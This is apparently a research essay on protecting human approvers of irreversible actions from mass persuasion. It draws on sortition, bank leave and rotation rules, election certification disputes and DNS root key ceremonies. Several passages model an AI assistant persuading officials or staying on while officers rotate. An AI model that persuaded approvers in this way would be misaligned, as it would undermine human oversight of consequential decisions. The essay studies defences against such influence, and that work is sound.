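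Influence could also come from inside the final group. In 1423 Francesco Foscari received 17 of 41 votes in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly been voting for a candidate nobody wanted, to push others toward Foscari, and then switched to him together. Venice sequestered its electors (Molinari, 2020, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*), but isolation could not prevent them from influencing each other.

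The list of Doges does not show clearly how well the system worked. Seven of the 43 Doges before 1268 came from their predecessor's family, compared with two of the 75 afterwards, but Mowbray and Gollmann attribute the change to an earlier reform rather than to the lots. In the eleventh century Venice stopped Doges from appointing a co-ruler, who was in effect their heir, and no Doge from then until 1268 came from the previous one's family. The lots also did not open the office to many new families, since 70 of the 75 later Doges came from families that already had seats on the Great Council in 1297.

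### Proposals for legislatures chosen by lot

Several modern writers want to use random selection to protect lawmaking from capture by wealthy or organized interests. Owen and Smith responded to a proposal by John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright to replace one chamber of a legislature with citizens chosen by lot. Members would serve for five years, or for two with the option of renewal.

Owen and Smith support wider use of selection by lot but argue that a random draw protects members only until they take their seats. After that, lobbyists know whom to approach and have years to do it. Elected politicians face the same pressure, but a party limits how far an individual member can be bought, and rival parties watch for misconduct. A citizen chosen by lot would have neither protection. Members who kept the same committee posts for years would be especially attractive targets.

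Owen and Smith's alternative borrows from the Athenian courts. A pool of 6,000 citizens would serve for one or two years, preferably with compulsory service. For each session, a lottery would form assemblies of 150 to 300 people and assign each assembly an issue. Anyone who served in one session would have to miss the next. The assemblies would judge proposals from elsewhere, because a body that set its own agenda would need leaders and alliances, and lobbyists could target both. Owen and Smith compare modern lobbying to the bribery of Athenian juries, and argue that large numbers, random assignment and short service would make it considerably harder.

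Bouricius proposes dividing the work among several bodies. One council chosen by lot would set the agenda. Groups of about a dozen volunteers would draft bills, and review panels of perhaps 150 people, serving three years, would hold hearings and revise them. A new jury of at least 400 people would then hear arguments for and against one bill and make the final decision by secret vote, without discussion.

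He argues that no single body can have all the qualities that lawmaking needs. Long terms build expertise but give corrupters time, and discussion helps people solve problems but can lead to groupthink. Under his plan, the review panel could have the expertise and the discussion, and someone who captured it would still need to convince a jury drawn after the panel had finished its work. An approval office could similarly have a standing group of specialists investigate a request, then leave the decision to officers drawn after the investigation.

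The two proposals differ on secrecy. Bouricius favors a secret ballot to protect against vote buying. Owen and Smith worry that secret ballots and private discussions make members less accountable to one another and to the public, and could therefore encourage corruption.

Other designs use longer terms. *Ensuring Fair Value* describes the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's plan for legislatures that each handle one issue. Members chosen by lot would serve for three years, and a third of the seats would change every year. If an attacker persuaded 5 percent of members a month, as in the earlier model of rotation, about 54 percent of members would be compromised on average. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) warns that existing designs could become as polarized, insular and corrupt as elected legislatures. It proposes short-term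 juries that choose between options from elected politicians.

These arguments all depend on an attacker having too little time to find and influence the members, not on members being harder to persuade than other people. They therefore give little reason to expect protection against an AI system that was already talking to much of the public before the draw. Dividing the work among several bodies would still help if members of one body noticed false claims that another had accepted.

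### Who informs a citizens' assembly

Modern citizens' assemblies are a closer test, because they bring together people chosen at least partly by lot to study a public question and make recommendations, which in most cases are not binding. Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by six House of Commons committees, brought together just over 100 people over six weekends in 2020 to recommend how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050.

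Several groups shared control over what the members heard. Climate Assembly UK explains that an advisory panel commented on which speakers to invite, what to ask them to cover, the written briefings and the questions members would vote on. The project's expert leads and Involve, a public participation organization, worked on the design. Parliamentary staff who specialize in balanced information signed off on all the work.

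This arrangement makes it harder for one biased organizer to choose all the evidence, but members still lack independent sources because they all rely on material that passed through the same process. An attacker who misled the organizers could reach the whole assembly without knowing who its members were.

Pile, in a paper for Net Zero Watch, alleges that campaigning and lobbying groups convened the assembly with money from special interests. Net Zero Watch campaigns against British climate policy, and the allegation does not establish that the evidence was misleading. Pile also objects that Parliament had already chosen the net zero target, so the members never decided whether to have one. This objection is sound, and it applies equally to an approval panel that may decide only how to carry out an action.

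Bouricius worries that staff who present both sides of a bill could steer the jury. He proposes a separate council, also chosen by lot, to hear complaints about bias and to hire and dismiss staff. Owen and Smith would draw the facilitators by lot and have an advisory board oversee the briefings and the choice of experts.

### Contact with members between meetings

Owen and Smith report that assemblies generally limit contact with interest groups, parties and the media, but they give no figures on how often lobbyists try to contact members. They also suggest that assemblies may have escaped outside pressure largely because they have had little power. If so, their record would be weak evidence that a panel would escape such pressure when its consent could release a weapon or erase an archive.

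An assembly's exposure to persuasion depends on how many months it lasts as well as how many days it meets. British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on electoral reform had 160 members and met on about a dozen weekends over 11 months. An attacker who won over 5 percent of the unpersuaded members each month would have had 43 percent of the assembly by the end, compared with 5 percent if it had finished within a month.

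Keeping members' names secret would do little to protect them from persuasion by an AI assistant they already use at home, especially if they ask it to explain the briefings between weekends. An approval panel can avoid most of that exposure by hearing the evidence and deciding in one sitting, as an Athenian jury did. But it should be able to postpone the decision and call its own witnesses, because with only one day and one set of briefings, it would depend entirely on whoever prepared them.

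## Bank rules and fraud data on compulsory leave and job rotation

Unlike Athenian jurors, who served for a day, most approvers hold permanent jobs, which gives an attacker years to try to persuade them. Banks have a similar problem with employees who steal. Two standard remedies are compulsory leave, which keeps an employee away long enough that someone else has to do the job, and job rotation, which moves employees between posts or clients.

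### Two weeks away from the desk

Many embezzlers have to keep making false entries to hide their thefts. Suppose a clerk pockets a customer's payment of $1,000. To keep the customer from complaining, the clerk credits the account with a second customer's payment, then credits the second customer with a third customer's payment, and so on. If the clerk is away, nobody makes the next false entry, and a customer soon calls to ask where a payment went.

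The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) applies this reasoning to American banks. The central bank issued it after illegal activities had caused large trading losses, and last revised it in October 2025. Employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, should be absent for at least two consecutive weeks. The Federal Reserve attaches several conditions:

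- The absence lasts long enough for all pending transactions to clear.
- Another employee does the absent person's daily work.
- The absent employee has no remote access to systems and records.
- Colleagues do not carry out instructions from the absent employee.
- Managers document any exceptions and tell the internal auditors about them.

A bank can rotate assignments instead, which may suit small banks that would struggle to cover a two-week absence. Either way, the Federal Reserve considers it most important that someone else does the employee's daily work. Nobody else checks work that is left until the employee returns.

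### Jérôme Kerviel's untaken vacation

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, made huge unauthorized bets on share prices that lost the bank €4.9 billion. He hid the bets by entering fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. This needed constant upkeep, because he had to delete the fictitious trades before anyone tried to confirm them and replace them with new ones. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, lists 947 of these trades.

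Kerviel was reluctant to take vacation. A senior manager raised this formally four times in the year or so before the fraud was discovered, but accepted his explanations, which repeatedly mentioned his father's death. The inspectors treated the missed vacation as one of the lesser warning signs. The market-risk department alone had raised 25 alerts involving him. A check on the bank's regulatory capital exposed the fraud in January 2008.

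Even a two-week vacation might not have exposed Kerviel. Some of his fictitious trades had start dates about a month ahead, and the bank normally confirmed such trades only a few days before those dates. If he had left just after entering them, he could have been back before anyone checked. The Federal Reserve's condition that all pending transactions clear would have required a longer absence.

Kerviel's assistant, who had entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades, could also have kept the false records going during his leave. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question the assistant, and left the matter to the courts. Even an innocent assistant might have followed instructions that Kerviel phoned in, which is why the American guidance forbids colleagues to act on such instructions.

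A supervisor's absence made the fraud easier. Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and for two and a half months nobody supervised him day to day. In March, Kerviel himself validated the earnings of his main trading account. His hidden position grew from about €850 million in late January to more than €5 billion by the end of March. An agency that sends approvers on leave without assigning their work to someone else could create the same opportunity.

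The bank later looked for similar frauds among its other traders. Its inspectors examined 315 employees whose trades or behavior, including low use of vacation, raised concerns, and found nobody using Kerviel's methods. Many honest people skip vacations, so an untaken vacation is a reason to check someone's work but only weak evidence of fraud.

### Losses in organizations with and without leave rules

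The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks fraud examiners about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In 27 percent of those cases, the victim organization had job rotation or mandatory vacation. The share was 8 percent among organizations with fewer than 100 employees and 32 percent among larger ones.

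| Control | Share of cases | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Employee support programs | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 and 12 months |

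Fraud losses were about half as large at organizations with job rotation or mandatory vacation, but they were also half as large at organizations with a code of conduct. A written code probably does not halve fraud by itself. More likely, organizations that have one are better run in other ways, and the same may be true of organizations that require vacations.

The survey also includes only detected frauds, which can distort the comparison. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer 100 frauds of $50,000 and 100 of $500,000. The group without compulsory leave detects 40 of the small frauds and 60 of the large ones, so its median detected loss is $500,000. In the other group, compulsory leave exposes 40 more of the small frauds, but only after the money is gone. That group detects 80 small frauds and 60 large ones, so its median detected loss is $50,000, even though both groups lost the same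 amount.

If compulsory leave deters people from stealing, the survey misses the main benefit of such leave, because it includes only frauds that happened. The 27 percent figure also covers only organizations that discovered a fraud, so it does not show how common these rules are in general.

In ACFE's data, cases where the fraudster refused to take vacations had a median loss of $250,000, among the highest for any warning sign, compared with $104,000 for all cases. This fits the idea that a thief needs to be present, but the cause could run the other way, since someone hiding a large fraud has more reason to avoid taking time off.

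### Loan officers who expect a successor

Better evidence comes from a bank in Argentina that recommended moving each business borrower to a new loan officer after three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied 100 officers and 1,248 firms there. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5. An officer who reported that a firm was in trouble was therefore admitting that the earlier lending might have been a mistake.

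The researchers compared these ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms. By the end of an officer's second year with a firm, the officer's ratings had become uninformative and too optimistic. Once the researchers allowed for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. By the end of the third year, when a successor was probably about to arrive, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points.

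The change also appeared among officers who ended up keeping their firms, so it came from expecting a successor. Computer-generated ratings, which used financial data without the officer's judgment, showed no such pattern.

A simplified version of the researchers' model explains why officers changed their behavior. Suppose half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 70 percent of the time, and a skilled officer notices a bad loan 65 percent of the time. For unskilled officers, the figures are 30 and 35 percent. If the bank expects officers to report the problems they notice, this is how it would judge an officer in each situation:

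| What happens | Chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|
| The officer reports a bad loan | 44% |
| The officer reports nothing, and there is no successor | 52% |
| The officer reports nothing, and neither does a successor | 59% |
| The officer reports nothing, but a successor reports a bad loan | 19% |

An officer who has noticed a bad loan looks better by hiding it if there is no successor. When there is a successor, who has an even chance of finding the loan, hiding it leaves the officer with an average of 39 percent, and reporting it is the better choice.

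Officers' actual careers followed a similar pattern. Officers who downgraded a firm in their third year with it went on to manage 15 percent fewer firms. When a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as great. New officers suffered no harm from reporting problems in their first six months. The oldest quarter of officers did not change their ratings as rotation approached, perhaps because their reputations were already settled.

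The Argentine officers were hiding something they knew, whereas a persuaded approver sincerely believes the request is right. Expecting a successor would therefore help most when approvers have begun to doubt an earlier decision and are embarrassed to say so. It might also make approvers check a persuasive case more carefully before signing, but the study did not test that.

The deterrent effect of a successor also depends on good records. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argues that when the important information is soft, meaning nobody else can verify it, a bank cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad result. Both then have less reason to work hard, and rotation can hurt performance. Similarly, if an approver was won over in an unrecorded conversation, the successor has little to check. An agency could reduce this problem by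 requiring approvers to keep every message and document that influenced a decision.

### Borrowers whose loan officer is away

A bank can also lose useful knowledge when it replaces a loan officer. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, followed 187,000 small-business clients of BancoEstado, a Chilean bank, from 2006 to 2008. The bank's 480 loan officers judged borrowers partly on impressions from visits and conversations. When a client's officer was away or had left, the client's chance of getting a new loan in a given month fell from about 6.0 percent to 4.8 percent. The chance that a client in good standing would miss a payment rose from about 4.0 percent to 4.9 percent.

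The effects depended on why the officer was gone:

- **Sickness** gave officers little chance to brief anyone. New lending fell by about a fifth, and clients became more likely to borrow from other banks.
- **Maternity leave** also reduced lending, but clients had taken out more loans in the month before it began.
- **Resignation** caused no clear fall in lending, probably because departing officers had time to brief their successors and wanted to protect their reputations. Late payments still rose.
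- **Dismissal** caused the largest fall in lending. Drexler and Schoar think that some of these officers had been renewing loans to failing clients to hide their own mistakes.

Compulsory leave can be planned, so it should disrupt work less than sudden illness. But the rush of loans before maternity leave suggests that approvers about to go on leave may hurry through pending requests, and a requester who has persuaded one of them has good reason to encourage this. An agency could stop approvers from signing irreversible requests in their last few days before leave.

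Stand-ins also turned down more applications, and the approval rate fell by about 5 percentage points. A bank loses business when a stand-in refuses a good borrower. An agency guarding an archive may accept some unnecessary refusals, because it can reconsider a refusal but cannot reverse an erasure.

### Customs officers who buy their postings

Many customs services move officers between ports and border posts to break up corrupt relationships. Bergin (2023) reviewed the research on such rotation for U4, an anti-corruption resource center, in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*. The research consisted almost entirely of economic models and laboratory experiments, including Abbink's bribery game.

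The few reports from real customs offices suggest that rotation helps, but they are weak evidence. In 2002 Moldova moved 80 percent of the staff at its customs office in Cahul. The customs service said the office then collected more revenue in a week than it had in the previous month, but the service was reporting on itself, and one unusual week could have many causes. In a survey of 107 customs employees in Kenya, 70 percent agreed that rotation had improved revenue collection, but they were judging their own employer's policy.

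Rotation can also increase corruption if managers run it unfairly. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took more bribes to recover the cost. In Mexico, someone in the customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups. Senior officials can also use transfers to punish subordinates who refuse to take part in corruption. In an approval office, a manager persuaded by an attacker could transfer an officer who kept refusing approval. Having someone outside the office draw postings by lot would make this harder.

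Rotation may also strengthen people who stay in one place. Bergin describes an economic model by Bayar in which clients find it too expensive to befriend each new official, so a local middleman does it for all of them and charges a commission. Corruption can then become cheaper than it was before rotation. In the model, moving officials often enough discourages the middleman, who has to pay for each new connection.

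An AI assistant that serves an approval office could be in the same position. It would stay while the officers changed, and would have more information about the office than any newcomer. Frequent rotation would do little to deter it, because starting a conversation with a new officer takes almost no effort. The office might do better to change the assistant when it changes the officers, or to have newcomers work without one for a while.

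### A fresh reader for a persuaded officer's files

Compulsory leave exposes embezzlers mainly because they can't maintain their false records while they are away. An approver who has been persuaded doesn't need to maintain a deception, so leave would have to work either by interrupting the persuader's contact with the approver or by giving someone else a reason to read the files.

It is unclear how much a two-week break in contact would achieve by itself. Hackenburg's experiments found that the effect of the AI conversations had mostly faded after five to ten months, but did not measure it after a few weeks. The Federal Reserve's ban on remote access would cut an officer off from an assistant at work, but not from a similar one at home. A break could help more against a persuader who has to keep answering new doubts, since the officer would have time to think without hearing the replies.

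A second reader is more promising. Suppose an officer has approved 20 requests, three of which a careful reader would have refused. A stand-in who rereads five of the 20 at random has a 60 percent chance of seeing at least one of those three. Rereading ten raises the chance to 89 percent. The stand-in only needs to notice that the approval was wrong, and doesn't have to suspect anyone of dishonesty.

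That works only if the stand-in has not been persuaded by the same argument. Suppose an attacker has persuaded 15 of an agency's 60 officers. One of the 15 goes on leave, and the agency picks a stand-in at random from the other 59 officers. The chance that the stand-in is unpersuaded and sees at least one of the bad approvals among ten files is about 68 percent. If the attacker has persuaded 45 officers, that chance falls to 23 percent. The agency could improve these odds by borrowing a stand-in from an institution with different briefings and a different AI assistant.

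A normal handover could undo this protection. Drexler and Schoar's results suggest that a good briefing preserves what the departing officer knows, but a persuaded officer would also pass on the persuader's arguments, and the stand-in would hear them from a trusted colleague. The stand-in should therefore read the original records and write down a provisional decision before talking to the absent officer or reading that officer's notes.

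Timing also matters more for an irreversible action than for theft. A bank that discovers an embezzler after eight months instead of twelve saves four months of losses. An agency that deletes its archive can't recover it by discovering the mistake eight months later, so the stand-in would need to review approved requests before anyone carries them out. For the few requests that can wait, the agency could hold each one until one of its approvers has been on leave and a stand-in has read the file.

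## Election records on pairing officials from rival parties

A stand-in is most useful when the persuader's argument has not already worked on them. American election offices try to find such a person by pairing people from rival parties. In many states, a Democrat and a Republican travel together to collect ballots from drop boxes. Similar pairs check disputed signatures and copy votes from damaged ballots onto clean ones that a machine can read. In Colorado, two-party teams also enter votes from randomly selected paper ballots into software that compares them with the machines' records (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*).

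### Signature checks in Colorado and election boards in Ohio

Colorado conducts its elections mostly by mail, and voters sign the envelope. State law sets out how election judges, the state's term for poll workers, check the signature:

1. One judge, or a machine, compares the signature with those in the voter's record. If it matches, the ballot goes on to be counted.
2. If it does not seem to match, two other judges from different parties examine it together.
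3. They can set the ballot aside only if both agree that the signatures differ.
4. The county clerk then writes to the voter, who has until eight days after the election to confirm having returned the ballot.

This rule stops a judge from rejecting the other party's voters without a rival's agreement. It gives less protection against forgery, because a forger has to fool only the first judge.

Ohio divides control of each county election office between rival parties. The election board has four members, two from each of the two leading parties, and its director and deputy director must belong to different parties. If the board ties, Ohio's secretary of state, an elected politician with a party affiliation, makes the final decision. If a false belief has won over everyone in the secretary's party, that party's two board members can force a tie and the secretary can settle it their way, so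 the even split protects no better than a one-party board would.

### What rivals notice and what they miss

Democrats and Republicans tend to trust different news sources and politicians, so a false claim that convinces one may make the other suspicious. In terms of the earlier probability models, their chances of being fooled may be negatively correlated. Rivals also have a reason to look for problems, because exposing the other side's misconduct helps their own party. An officer who exposes a colleague's mistake, by contrast, may embarrass the whole office.

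Officials from rival parties have no incentive to check each other when both parties want the same thing. For example, neither party gains much from exposing a rule that keeps new parties off the ballot. Independents and small parties usually have no seat, even though roughly half of Colorado's registered voters belong to no party.

Officials from rival parties can also depend on the same records. In November 2026 the board of Lucas County, Ohio, certified totals that left out 2,567 valid ballots, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results* (2026). Staff had moved those results to external drives while they rebuilt a database, then forgot to load them back. The incomplete totals put a Republican 40 votes ahead in a state legislative race. That margin triggered an automatic recount, and workers preparing for it found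 the missing results when they rechecked the underlying records. Adding those results put the Democrat ahead. Members of both parties had seen the same incomplete totals, so their rivalry gave them no reason to disagree.

As with other mixed panels, a persuader who tailors a separate message to each official could also get around the rivalry.

Few studies measure how two-party staffing affects error, fraud or public trust. The closest evidence is about officials who run elections alone. Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson compared counties that narrowly elected a Democratic clerk with counties that narrowly elected a Republican one, and found similar election results, turnout and policies. There may therefore be little partisan manipulation for mixed teams to prevent, though the teams and other safeguards could be part of the reason. A state could test the practice by giving the same damaged ballots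 to mixed pairs and same-party pairs and comparing their mistakes.

### Tina Peters and the Mesa County voting machines

Tina Peters, a Republican, ran elections in Mesa County, Colorado, as its elected clerk. After the 2020 presidential election, many people falsely believed that voting machines had switched votes from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. In May 2021, when state officials and the manufacturer came to update the county's voting software, Peters brought in an outsider who used a local man's security badge and posed as him. Copies of the machines' hard drives later appeared online.

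In August 2024 a jury convicted Peters on seven of ten counts, including three of attempting to influence a public servant, one of conspiracy to commit criminal impersonation, and one of official misconduct. It acquitted her of the other three, including identity theft. The judge sentenced her to nine years. Peters maintained that she had been preserving election records. The verdict established that she had deceived officials to get the outsider in, and did not depend on whether the machines had counted correctly. The county's district attorney, also a Republican, separately investigated her claims of vote manipulation and found no support for them.

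Peters's deputy and her elections manager both pleaded guilty to related offenses, so three senior people in one office had gone along with the plan. State and company employees were in the room during the update, but they were there to install software and had been misled about the visitor's identity. A Democratic observer might have been deceived in the same way. A rule that a Democratic official had to approve each visitor after checking their identity would have been a bigger obstacle.

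Colorado tightened its rules in 2022 with a law that requires continuous video surveillance of voting equipment and key-card access to the rooms that hold it. The law also bans copying a voting system's hard drive without the state's permission and makes tampering with voting equipment a felony. These measures mostly record or punish misconduct, so they deter someone who sincerely believes they are doing right less than someone acting for personal gain. But cameras that the clerk cannot switch off make it harder to enter the rooms secretly.

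Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, commuted Peters's sentence in 2026, leaving her convictions in place, and said she had taken responsibility for her crimes. Cohen (2026) reports in *Jared Polis said Tina Peters took responsibility for her crimes* that she soon posted that Democrats "will try to destroy you". Peters was on parole in August 2026, and Slevin (2026) found in *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again* that its terms left her free to return to election work. In September, Democracy Docket's *Top GOP election official emailed with anti-voting activists* reported that Colorado's highest court had "shut the door" on her.

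### Refusals to certify results, 2020 to 2026

The same false belief reached county officials across the country. After an election, a local board checks the count and certifies it by signing a statement that the process is complete. Officials rarely voted against certifying before 2020, according to ProPublica.

*Election Certification* (Miller Karalunas, 2025), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for voting rights, counts more than 30 local officials who have refused to certify results since then. They served in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Utah and Virginia. *A legal roadmap to protect the 2024 election*, by the watchdog group CREW, counted 35 in eight states, including Nevada, before that year's presidential election. The true total is probably higher, since newspaper reporters found at least 19 in Georgia alone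 between 2020 and 2024.

Most of these officials lost the vote to their colleagues. In a few counties, the board itself refused, tied or missed its deadline:

| County and election | What the board did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Otero, New Mexico, 2022 primary | Refused 3–0 | State officials went to court, and the board certified |
| Esmeralda, Nevada, 2022 primary | Refused | Officials counted all 317 ballots by hand, then certified |
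| Cochise, Arizona, November 2022 | Missed the deadline | A court ordered the board to certify |
| Delta, Michigan, May 2024 recall | Tied 2–2 | The state sent a letter, and the board certified 4–0 |
| Washoe, Nevada, July 2024 recounts | Refused 3–2 | The secretary of state sued, and the board reversed itself |

Some of these boards had no built-in balance between the parties. Brookings explains that elected county commissioners or supervisors usually certify results in Arizona, Nevada and most of Pennsylvania. All three commissioners in Otero County were Republicans, and they cited debunked claims about voting machines in refusing to certify results, according to Democracy Docket's *How rogue counties could throw the midterms into chaos*. Truthout reported that they relented partly because they feared jail.

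Party balance did not guarantee certification either. Delta County's evenly split board failed to certify because its two Republicans voted no. When a board must act, a tie has the same effect as a refusal, so an even split makes it easier for a misled minority to cause harm. The opposite is true of an approval panel, where a tie leaves the archive intact.

After hours of public complaints, Washoe County Commissioner Clara Andriola asked whether the commissioners could reject the results. An assistant district attorney wrongly told them to vote their conscience. On that advice, Andriola cast the deciding vote against certifying the results, which included her own primary victory by nearly 19 points. She learned of the error that evening, but reversing the decision took another week and a lawsuit. Officials from rival parties can make the same mistake if they all consult the same lawyer or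 AI assistant.

In Wayne County, Michigan, two Republican board members first opposed certifying the November 2020 results and then voted for it. Phone recordings later revealed that President Trump pressed them after the vote not to sign the official statement. They left without signing and tried to withdraw their votes the next day, but state law did not allow it. That restriction protected the decision because certification was the safe outcome. For an irreversible action, by contrast, a refusal should be final, but an officer should be able to withdraw an approval until someone carries out the action.

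### Colorado's repeat refusals

Colorado's county boards generally consist of the clerk and a representative of each major party, and a majority can certify the results. Board members refused to certify in five counties in November 2023 and in seven in November 2024. In November 2026, Republicans refused in Arapahoe, Boulder, Douglas, El Paso, Gunnison and Jefferson counties. Their colleagues outvoted them, and the secretary of state certified the statewide results on November 27. If Colorado had required every member to sign, these refusals would have blocked certification in five to seven of its 64 counties each time.

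The refusers were not all acting on the same false belief. Those in 2024 pointed to a real leak of passwords from the secretary of state's office, although state officials said the leak had not compromised any voting equipment. In 2026 the Arapahoe member gave no public reason, and the Jefferson County party chair said he could not get an answer to a question. David Brown, the Boulder member, argued that the board had to vouch for a system it had no power to inspect. Hausmann (2026) notes in *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP* that Brown offered no evidence of wrongdoing. The Boulder clerk called the refusal a political stunt.

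Brown's complaint has some merit, because a signature means little if the signer may look only at selected evidence. Approvers who see only the requester's summary could fairly make the same complaint. But checking a system more thoroughly and letting one member block the result are separate remedies.

Most of the officials named in these records are Republicans, and the false story about 2020 spread mainly among Republican voters. The records are therefore weak evidence of whether Democrats would resist a false belief that suited their own side. Members of the same party also did not always vote alike. In El Paso County, the Republican clerk certified results that the Republican Party's representative refused to sign.

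These refusals are closer to mass persuasion than most evidence on bribery or fraud, because many of the officials acted on claims that had reached millions of people. But those claims came largely through broadcasts and social media rather than conversations tailored to each official.

### Taking the decision away from the board

Many states have tried to remove the discretion of the boards that certify elections, rather than look for better board members. After 2020, Michigan's voters amended the state constitution to make certification a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty", based only on the official returns. If a county board still refuses to certify, it must hand its records to the state board, which certifies in its place. The county pays the costs, and its board members must attend until the work is done.

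The Delta County tie tested this arrangement. The two Republicans distrusted the machines because three commissioners had lost a recall election by nearly identical margins, with 72, 72 and 73 percent of voters against them. In a letter, the state explained how officials had checked the count, what the law required and what would happen if the board refused to certify. The board voted unanimously to certify one day after receiving it. Certification required only the members' votes, so the letter may have worked without changing their minds.

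Georgia reached a similar position through the courts. Julie Adams, a Republican member of the Fulton County board, sued for the right to withhold certification until she received more data, and the county's superior court rejected her claim. In a separate case, the same court struck down a state election board rule that would have allowed a "reasonable inquiry" before certification. The state's supreme court upheld that decision in 2025. Courts in such cases reason that disputes about fraud belong in a court, which can hear evidence from both sides. Oklahoma's supreme court warned in 1909 that letting untrained officials investigate elections would itself invite fraud.

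Removing discretion works here because the board's correct action can be defined in advance, which is to certify the totals it receives. Removing discretion does not make those totals correct, as Lucas County found, and it can also move power to fewer people. In Colorado, the secretary of state alone can certify for a county that refuses, so an attacker would need to mislead one official instead of a board.

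An agency cannot decide whether to erase an archive by fixed rules alone, because someone has to judge whether erasure is wise, but rules can settle parts of the decision. The system could reject every erasure request unless a technician has restored the backup copy and confirmed that it is complete. No approver, however sincerely persuaded, could waive that test. The panel would have less to judge, and its only power would be to refuse requests that passed the test.

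### Ties and empty seats at the Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on money in national elections. It has six seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Opening an investigation or imposing a penalty takes four votes, so three members of one party need at least one other vote.

Ties became much more common as the parties grew further apart. A 2017 report by Ann Ravel, then a Democratic commissioner, found ties on 2.9 percent of substantive enforcement votes in cases closed in 2006 and on more than 30 percent in cases closed in 2016. Even in the 2016 cases, most of these votes did not end in a tie.

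Vacancies have stopped the commission more completely, because it also needs four members to hold meetings and take enforcement action. By December 7, 2026, it had lacked that quorum for 19 months, its longest lapse (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Two Republican commissioners had resigned, and President Trump had fired a Democratic one. Another Republican later left to run for Congress, so only two Democrats remained. More than 300 enforcement cases had piled up, and about a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

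Critics see the tied votes and vacancies as failures of enforcement. A campaign that breaks the rules may escape a penalty because three commissioners object, or because there are too few commissioners to vote. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that follows money in politics, compared the months without a quorum to a game without a referee.

Defenders answer that Congress split the commission evenly after the Watergate scandal so that neither party could use investigations against the other. They see ties as part of that protection. A wrongful investigation during a campaign could make a candidate lose the election, and that loss could not be undone later. A tie in a case that deserved a penalty usually does less harm.

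The argument depends on whether wrongful approval or wrongful refusal is worse. For an action as final as erasing an archive, wrongful approval is clearly worse, so the defenders' reading applies. It applies better to ties than to vacancies, because commissioners who tie have at least examined the case and disagreed, while a commission without a quorum hasn't examined it at all.

Vacancies also let either party stop the whole body from acting. The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on the evening of December 7. A month earlier, former Republican commissioners had warned that Democrats could block such nominees "indefinitely" after taking control of the Senate, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*. Confirming both would give the commission four members, so every enforcement decision would have to be unanimous.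 An approval office that pairs rivals could keep a resignation from leaving a seat empty by having each side name alternates in advance.

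## Case reports on approvers from separate institutions and countries

The people who guard the master key of the internet's address system work for different organizations and come from many countries. They therefore have less in common than election officials from rival parties, who usually share a county, an office and a set of records.

### The key to the internet's root zone

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered these records on the way, and every chain of signatures leads back to one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate that performs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions.

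Four times a year, IANA holds a public key ceremony in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. The participants use the root key to sign the working keys that Verisign, a separate company, uses to sign the root zone from day to day. ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the root key is kept in a device that destroys its contents if anyone opens, drops or shakes it.

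About fifty people are involved in the ceremonies, and 21 of them are trusted community representatives, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community with no affiliation to ICANN, IANA or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists people from 17 countries. Fourteen of the 21 are cryptographic officers, who attend ceremonies. Each site has seven officers, all from different countries. The other seven representatives hold shares of a recovery key.

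IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to use the root zone's key signing key (KSK). The recovery share holders take part only after a disaster.

| Role | Number needed | What they can do | What they cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator and internal witness | 1 of each | Enter the safe room together | Open the safes |
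| Safe controllers | 2 | Open the safes | Enter the room or open the deposit boxes inside |
| Cryptographic officers | 3 of 7 | Unlock the boxes holding the smart cards that switch on the device | Reach the boxes |
| Recovery share holders | 5 of 7 | Decrypt a backup of the key | Reach the backup, which stays in the facility |

The representatives also act as witnesses. They follow a published script step by step, can object at any point, and report to the technical community on whether IANA followed the rules. But they have no say over what is in the root zone, such as who runs .com. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the root key to sign only the root zone's own set of keys, and each signature is valid for at most 21 days.

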